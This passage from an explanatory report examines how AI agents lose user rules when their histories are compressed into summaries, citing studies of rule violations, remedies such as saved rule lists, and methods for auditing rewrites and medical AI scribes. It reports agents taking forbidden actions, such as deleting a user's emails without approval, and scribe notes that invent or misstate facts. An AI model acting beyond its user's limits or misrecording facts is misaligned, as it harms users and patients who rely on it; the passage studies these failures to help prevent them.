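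Chen had three judge models reread 81 of the compacted histories and decide by majority whether the rule was still there. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it hadn't. One of the judges answered "dropped" every time, so a rule counted as surviving only if both of the others judged that it had. The 18 are therefore the clearest cases, and the 63 may include some in which the rule was still partly recognizable.

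A separate experiment gives better evidence that omitting the rules from the summary caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of episodes when it worked from a summary that omitted them, and in none when Chen put them back into the same summary. The model also obeyed the rules throughout an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the violations at that scale.

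Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke a company rule, with 15 episodes for each combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Whether an agent follows its rules depends mostly on which model writes its summaries. GLM-5.1 looks very reliable when it works from its own summaries, but breaks the rules in about half the episodes when either of the other two models writes them. The acting model still makes some difference, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke far fewer rules than DeepSeek-V4-Flash when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Tests of an agent's obedience should therefore include the model that will write its summaries, which may be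 a cheaper one.

Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect in their runs and found it much weaker. In the software task, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where it hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again and 26 of the 137 preserved ones, a difference that could also be due to chance. Losing the rule can't explain most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations in the software task, because in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction.

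The two sets of results are compatible. Chen tested each rule immediately after compaction with a request to break it. In ordinary work, an occasion to break the rule may never arise, and half of the constraints that the coding summaries dropped never became relevant again. The original and the summary still require different things, but only some situations expose the difference. Chen's 30% is thus an estimate of what happens when someone asks for the forbidden thing, and is little guide to how often an agent in daily use will do harm.

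### Why the retention figures disagree

The share of rules that survive ranges from about a sixth to four-fifths across these studies, so no single figure can be treated as the normal rate.

| Study | Who wrote the summaries | Length of history | Share of rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inserted constraints | three open models, GPT-5.4-mini and two mechanical methods | 100,000 tokens (220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini) | 17% |
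| Wang and colleagues, programmers' constraints | three open models and two mechanical methods | about 104,000 tokens | 1% to 29% |
| Salle and colleagues, software task | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex | 160,000 to 380,000 tokens | about 69% at the first compaction |
| Salle and colleagues, coding sessions | models in Claude Code | varied | 81% |
| Chen, 81 reread histories | models from several companies | a few thousand tokens | 22% |

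History length can't explain the pattern, because Salle and colleagues had the longest histories in the controlled experiments and some of the best retention. Wang and colleagues showed that history length clearly matters for any one model, but a stronger model seems able to compensate. Chen's histories were short, but the summaries had to be very short too. When Chen cut the permitted summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

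The rules were also of different kinds. Most constraints in the real coding sessions described the product, and summaries keep such constraints well, while Wang and colleagues' programmers mainly wrote prohibitions. It is fairer to compare the programmers' constraints with the sessions' limits on what the agent may change. Claude Code's summaries kept 63% of those limits, still more than twice the best result for the programmers' constraints, most likely because the models were stronger.

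Finally, the placement of a rule matters. All the rules in these studies came in ordinary messages or other parts of the history that compaction can rewrite. Compaction raised violations of Chen's company rules by 50 percentage points when they were user instructions and by 45 when they were entries in the agent's memory. When Chen moved the same rules into the system prompt, compaction caused no additional violations. A developer can put rules in the system prompt, but someone like Yue, typing a request into a chat, usually can't.

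### Was there room for the rule?

A summarizer has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a problem in communication theory. Alice has the whole history and may send Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question about the history and has to answer it from the message alone. They prove that, for a given error rate, the shortest sufficient summary is exactly as long as the shortest sufficient message from Alice. Existing mathematical results about such messages therefore apply to summaries of an agent's history.

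Suppose a user names 1,000 customers, out of a million, whose records the agent must never touch. To answer correctly about any customer who might come up, the summary needs at least

N × log₂(U ÷ N) = 1,000 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 10,000 bits

where N is the number of protected customers and U is the number of all customers. No cleverness in the writing can get below this. A summary that says "some customers are off limits" reads well and can't do the job.

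Tirmazi and colleagues ran a similar test on Anthropic's own compaction service. They gave it 15,000 items and told it that it would later be asked only whether a given item was on the list. Its answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure that answers such questions with an occasional false "yes", did much better at the same size. The test is harsh, since people don't normally use a prose summary as a database, but agents do collect long lists of files, messages and customers.

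For ordinary side constraints, the theory is more useful for ruling out a mathematical limit as the reason they get lost. "Don't action until I tell you to" is seven words long, and the summaries in Wang and colleagues' study ran to several hundred tokens, so there was plenty of room for it. Such a rule is lost because of how the summarizer is set up to prioritize information, which developers can change.

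The theory covers only one compaction, and Tirmazi and colleagues leave repeated compaction as an open problem. A single compaction is the most favourable case, because a later summary can't recover what an earlier one left out. An agent that can reopen its files can recover lost information, which is why Salle and colleagues saw steady scores, but it can recover only what somebody has written down outside the history.

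### Keeping rules out of the summary

The obvious remedy is to ask the summarizer to preserve every constraint. Wang and colleagues added that request to Anthropic's instructions and tested it on the chats. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open model, Qwen3. This is a large gain for such a short addition, but the summaries still omitted most of the constraints.

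Storing the rules separately from the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and save any standing instruction to a list, which the software attached after the summary. The list contained between 90.3% and 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the kind of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Results were weakest for constraints on actions, the kind that Yue's agent lost, averaging 88.2%.

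A list that copied everything the user wrote would score perfectly on retention, so an evaluator should also count the entries that aren't standing rules. The list is a rendering too, since each entry restates a constraint in one sentence and quotes a few of the user's words as evidence. A restatement could turn "probably need" into "must have", as rendering A does, and the quoted words would let someone notice the change.

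Chen's version avoids restatement by putting the rule back verbatim after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It didn't make the agents overcautious. Three models completed 99% of permitted requests this way, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the uncompacted history. But Chen's scenarios contain one rule that is easy to quote. A user who corrects an agent three times in the same way has also set a rule, but hasn't written a sentence stating it that the software could save.

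Saved rules also go out of date. Yue's instruction "don't action until I tell you to" was meant to lapse once she gave her approval. If the software repeats it after she has approved a batch of deletions, the agent will wait again unless the software also saves her approval. Similarly, if a shop's software saves "Never refund to a different card" but leaves "These rules end on 31 March" to the summarizer, the agent may keep applying the ban after the policy has ended.

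Tom's Hardware reports that after the incident, Yue's agent offered to make her request a permanent rule and wrote it to a memory file that survives compaction. That is much the same remedy, but it still depends on the model obeying the rule. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions when the rule was restated. The deletion tool in that experiment required no separate approval. For actions that are hard to undo, the software could require the user to press a button before the tool runs, whatever the summary contains. OpenClaw did have one control of this kind. Commenters told Yue that it responds to a message containing only the word "stop", but in her screenshots she had always written more than that.

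## How can a model's rewriting of documents and instructions be audited?

Auditing a rewrite starts with listing what the source contains and deciding which parts matter. Similarly, software can protect a standing instruction from a careless summary only if someone has first recognized the instruction as a rule.

Translation companies already have a standard for this, ISO 5060 (*Translation services*, 2024), which divides an evaluation into three phases. Evaluators first settle the specifications, the types of error, their weights and which errors are critical. They then draw a sample, fill in a scorecard and give a rating. Finally, they send feedback and resolve disputes. According to *What is ISO 5060:2024*, a guide from the trade association ATC, only departures from the specifications count as errors, so evaluators can't mark a translation down for a word they dislike. According to BSI's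 *Translation services*, the standard covers only human evaluation, so anyone who uses an LLM judge has to validate it separately.

### The brief and the list of units

Suppose the shop wants to give its AI agent a clearer version of the refund policy, and writes this brief:

> This text will replace the refund policy in our agent's instructions. The agent will have nothing else to work from. Keep every permission, limit, ban and date. Keep any uncertainty in the policy, and add nothing.

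Before seeing any rewrite, the auditor splits the policy into units and decides how each one must survive.

| Unit | Kind | What must survive | Error if lost or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff may refund without approval | permission | the sense | major |
| Up to $200 | quantity | the exact figure | critical |
| Larger refunds probably need a manager's sign-off | hedged condition | the sense, equally firm | major |
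| Never refund to a different card | prohibition | the exact words | critical |
| These rules end on 31 March | date | the exact date | major |
| Four short sentences; "sign-off" instead of "approval" | style | nothing | none |

An error is critical here if it could lose the shop money that the policy clearly protects, major if it could change the agent's behaviour in some other way, and minor otherwise. Such definitions need to be in writing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models grading the importance of the same medical details agreed barely more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, the kappa between two graders was 0.662, although the graders and most of the details were also different.

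Translators keep lists of protected terms that need exact wording, such as product names and defined legal terms. A program can easily search for these, but it can miss changes in the surrounding words. Rendering C would pass because it contains "never refund to a different card", even though the sentence now begins with "Staff must" and may not bind the agent.

For a long document, a model can draft the list and a person can correct it. Fox and colleagues wrote consultations, listed the facts in them, and had models extract the facts too. The models recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the researchers' lists, but the models' lists were longer, so someone still had to decide which facts mattered.

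### Three checks and a rule for deciding

The auditor compares the two texts in three ways:

- *Support:* does each claim in the rendering have a counterpart in the source?
- *Coverage:* does each unit of the source have a counterpart in the rendering?
- *Strength:* are the matching claims equally firm?

Earlier counts of faithfulness treated "must have" as unsupported. Here it counts only as a change of strength, which shows what kind of error it is. Such changes can matter a great deal in medicine. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate".

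The auditor also sets the decision rule in advance. In this case, the auditor rejects a rendering with a critical error, returns one with a major error for repair, and passes any other.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 |
| Coverage | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Strength | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 |
| **Average** | **93%** | **80%** | **94%** |
| **Decision** | **repair** | **reject** | **repair** |

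Each rendering fails a different check. B is rejected because it omits the ban. A can be corrected by restoring "probably need", and C by removing "to prevent fraud". C's addition is a major error because an agent might skip the sign-off for a customer who seems honest. Invented reasons also appear in real summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary gave "worsening control" as the reason for a higher dose of diabetes medication, but the record showed that doctors had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose.

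Because the policy is an instruction, the auditor also tests the agent on the refund cases from both texts and gives each failure the same severity as the unit involved.

The averages would mislead the shop. B would pass if the pass mark were 80%. A version that dropped only the ban would average 93%, the same as A, because it would keep four of the five units and get full marks on the other two checks.

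### A real contract decided by one total

Ontario's procurement agency approved 20 AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, based on their total scores. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), bidders could earn 20 of the 530 points for accurate notes and 159 for a presence in Ontario. They needed 371 points but had no minimum for accuracy, so a product could score zero on accuracy and still be approved.

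All the bidders produced notes from the same two simulated recordings. Nine of the 20 approved products invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note. The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score for it.

Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests used products from 2024 and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". He is right that the results can't show how accurate current products are, but the flaw in the scoring doesn't depend on the products' age. Ontario also didn't require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed a note. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that the government has since said it has acted on some of the recommendations.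 *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England found similar errors, with drugs and diagnoses transcribed wrongly. It also reports that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device.

### The reviewer's instructions can change the result

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Models identified possible errors in the 565 notes, and two further passes by models from different companies tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination that could not have happened. One note recorded a heart test as done when the patient still had to arrange it. Two of the products worked from audio, so some of their errors may have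 come from speech recognition.

The researchers then had one model review 1,295 of the possible errors again with different instructions. The model upheld 9.3% when told to refute an error wherever it could defensibly do so, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of the same notes counted as having at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Fox and colleagues don't consider either figure the true rate. An auditor should therefore set the reviewer's instructions before starting and publish them with the result. Strict reviewers also dismiss some kinds of suspected error more often than others. In the full audit, they upheld 32.2% of the suspected errors in doses and measurements but only 4.5% of the suspected cases of a plan or possibility written as done or definite. A strict reviewer could easily excuse rendering A, which is another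 reason to check strength separately.

### Omissions are hard to see

Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges on pairs of medical notes they had made to differ by a single error. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. The researchers' own commercial judge scored 0.518 on omissions. They attribute the low omission scores to the judge having no text to examine where something is missing.

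Listing the facts in the source and then looking for each one in the note worked better. A single prompt that did both flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. A series of separate calls flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. The separate calls also identified the missing fact and its severity, but they cost about ten times as much per note when each consultation had one note.

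Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes, so a person should look up the critical units herself. The refund policy has only two.

### How many rewrites are enough?

Suppose a model rewrites the policy 100 times and the ban survives every time. If the true chance of losing it is p, the chance of seeing no losses is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest loss rate that the sample can't rule out at 95% confidence:

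p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So the model may still lose the ban up to about 3% of the time. For other sample sizes with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of rewrites. Ruling out a loss rate above 1% takes 299 rewrites without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes almost 3,000. Small human checks have the same weakness. In the scribe audit, an independent clinician confirmed all 12 of the errors reviewed, but the 95% interval for the share of errors that were real starts at 75.8%.

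These calculations assume independent samples. A hundred rewrites of one policy show how the model treats that policy but provide little evidence of how it will treat another. Similarly, notes of the same consultation tend to share problems, so Fox and colleagues calculated their main intervals by resampling whole consultations.

Losses also add up when each rewrite starts from the previous one, as in context compaction. If the ban has a 97% chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving ten is:

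0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

At a 3% loss rate per rewrite, the agent would have about a one in four chance of losing the ban after ten rewrites and a 46% chance after 20. A test of 100 rewrites without a failure can't rule this out, because the true loss rate could still be as high as roughly 3%. Keeping the risk over ten rewrites below 5% requires a loss rate of at most 0.51% per rewrite, and showing that would take 585 rewrites without a failure.

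The real risk may be higher or lower, since the chance of losing a rule can change as the text around it changes. Rewriting from the original each time keeps errors from accumulating. If that isn't possible, the auditor should at least compare the latest version with the original. A reviewer who sees only one step at a time could accept a change from "probably need" to "need", and then another from "need" to "must have".

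### Validating an LLM judge

Checking hundreds of rewrites usually requires an LLM judge, and its mistakes distort the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from medical screening. People first label a sample of renderings as faithful or unfaithful. Let q₁ be the share of faithful renderings that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. If θ is the true share of faithful renderings, the share p that the judge passes is:

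p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term counts the faithful renderings that pass, and the second counts the unfaithful ones that pass by mistake. Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. If the judge passes 60% of the renderings, the corrected figure is 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 50%. If it passes 87%, the corrected figure is 95%. The uncorrected pass rate is therefore too high for a poor model and too low for a good one.

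In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, which uses the same q₁ and q₀, about 200 labelled items narrow the 95% interval to ten percentage points if half of them are unfaithful and the judge grades a very large number of renderings. Auditors may have to create unfaithful examples by deleting or altering text. These examples may not behave like real errors. Fox and colleagues found that the thresholds they set on constructed notes didn't carry over to real ones.

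q₀ also depends on the mix of errors in the labelled items. A judge that catches 90% of additions and 10% of omissions has a q₀ of 0.82 if nine in ten of the labelled errors are additions and the rest are omissions, but 0.50 if the two are equally common, so it is safer to report q₀ separately for each kind of error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using one set of labelled items to correct several models' scores without justification, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's output than on another's.

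The correction improves only the estimate of the overall rate. It can't identify which renderings the judge got wrong, so it doesn't help someone checking a single contract.

### When the people disagree

Human labels are not always a reliable standard. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an LLM judge and an expert labelled 320 responses and had a kappa of 0.52 on one category. Two experts reached only 0.54 on a subset of the same responses, so the distinction was hard for people too, and replacing the judge would probably not have helped much. Auditors should therefore have at least two people label some of the same items before attributing low agreement to the judge.

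People can reasonably disagree about whether a rewrite changed the meaning. If "probably need a manager's sign-off" becomes "usually need a manager's sign-off", the answer depends on how they read "probably", which is ambiguous. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable, or giving them a "maybe" option, instead of forcing a choice. In its simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge model more than any other change tested. In a case study of toxic comments, the usual way of choosing a judge could pick one that matched people's decisions 34% less often than the best available.

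If people can't agree whether "usually" in a rewrite means the same as "probably" in the original, the editor can often just keep "probably". If a summary has no room for the original wording, the owner of the policy should decide, and the audit should record the disagreement.

People may also agree too readily that something is an error. The two clinicians in the scribe audit accepted 45 of the 46 suspected errors they saw, including all 13 that the models had not upheld. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of the errors could have been real, or that clinicians could tend to accept whatever they are asked to check. Adding some suspected errors that are known to be false would help to distinguish between these explanations.

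### What should a person still read for?

A list of units can miss tone, emphasis and implication. Suppose a rewrite keeps every sentence of the refund policy word for word but puts "Never refund to a different card" under the heading "Helpful tips". The rewrite would pass all three checks, but a reader could take the ban as advice.

Some of this is a fault in the list, not the method. People listing the contents of a medical consultation tend to think of drugs and diagnoses, but *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI notes most often omitted the patient's social and emotional circumstances, normal findings, and symptoms the patient had reported. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* found that models were poor at capturing what patients felt and valued. An auditor can add "the patient is afraid of surgery" to the list and check it like any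 other unit.

She can't list every effect of order, headings or missing context, so somebody should also read both texts in full. This reader can follow Carroll's order, starting with the rendering and writing down what is being asked, how firmly and on whose authority. She then reads the source and notes any surprises. She should look for claims that are no longer attributed to anyone, warnings that now sound routine, and permissions that seem wider because a restriction has moved or disappeared. For an instruction, each surprise can become another test case for the agent.
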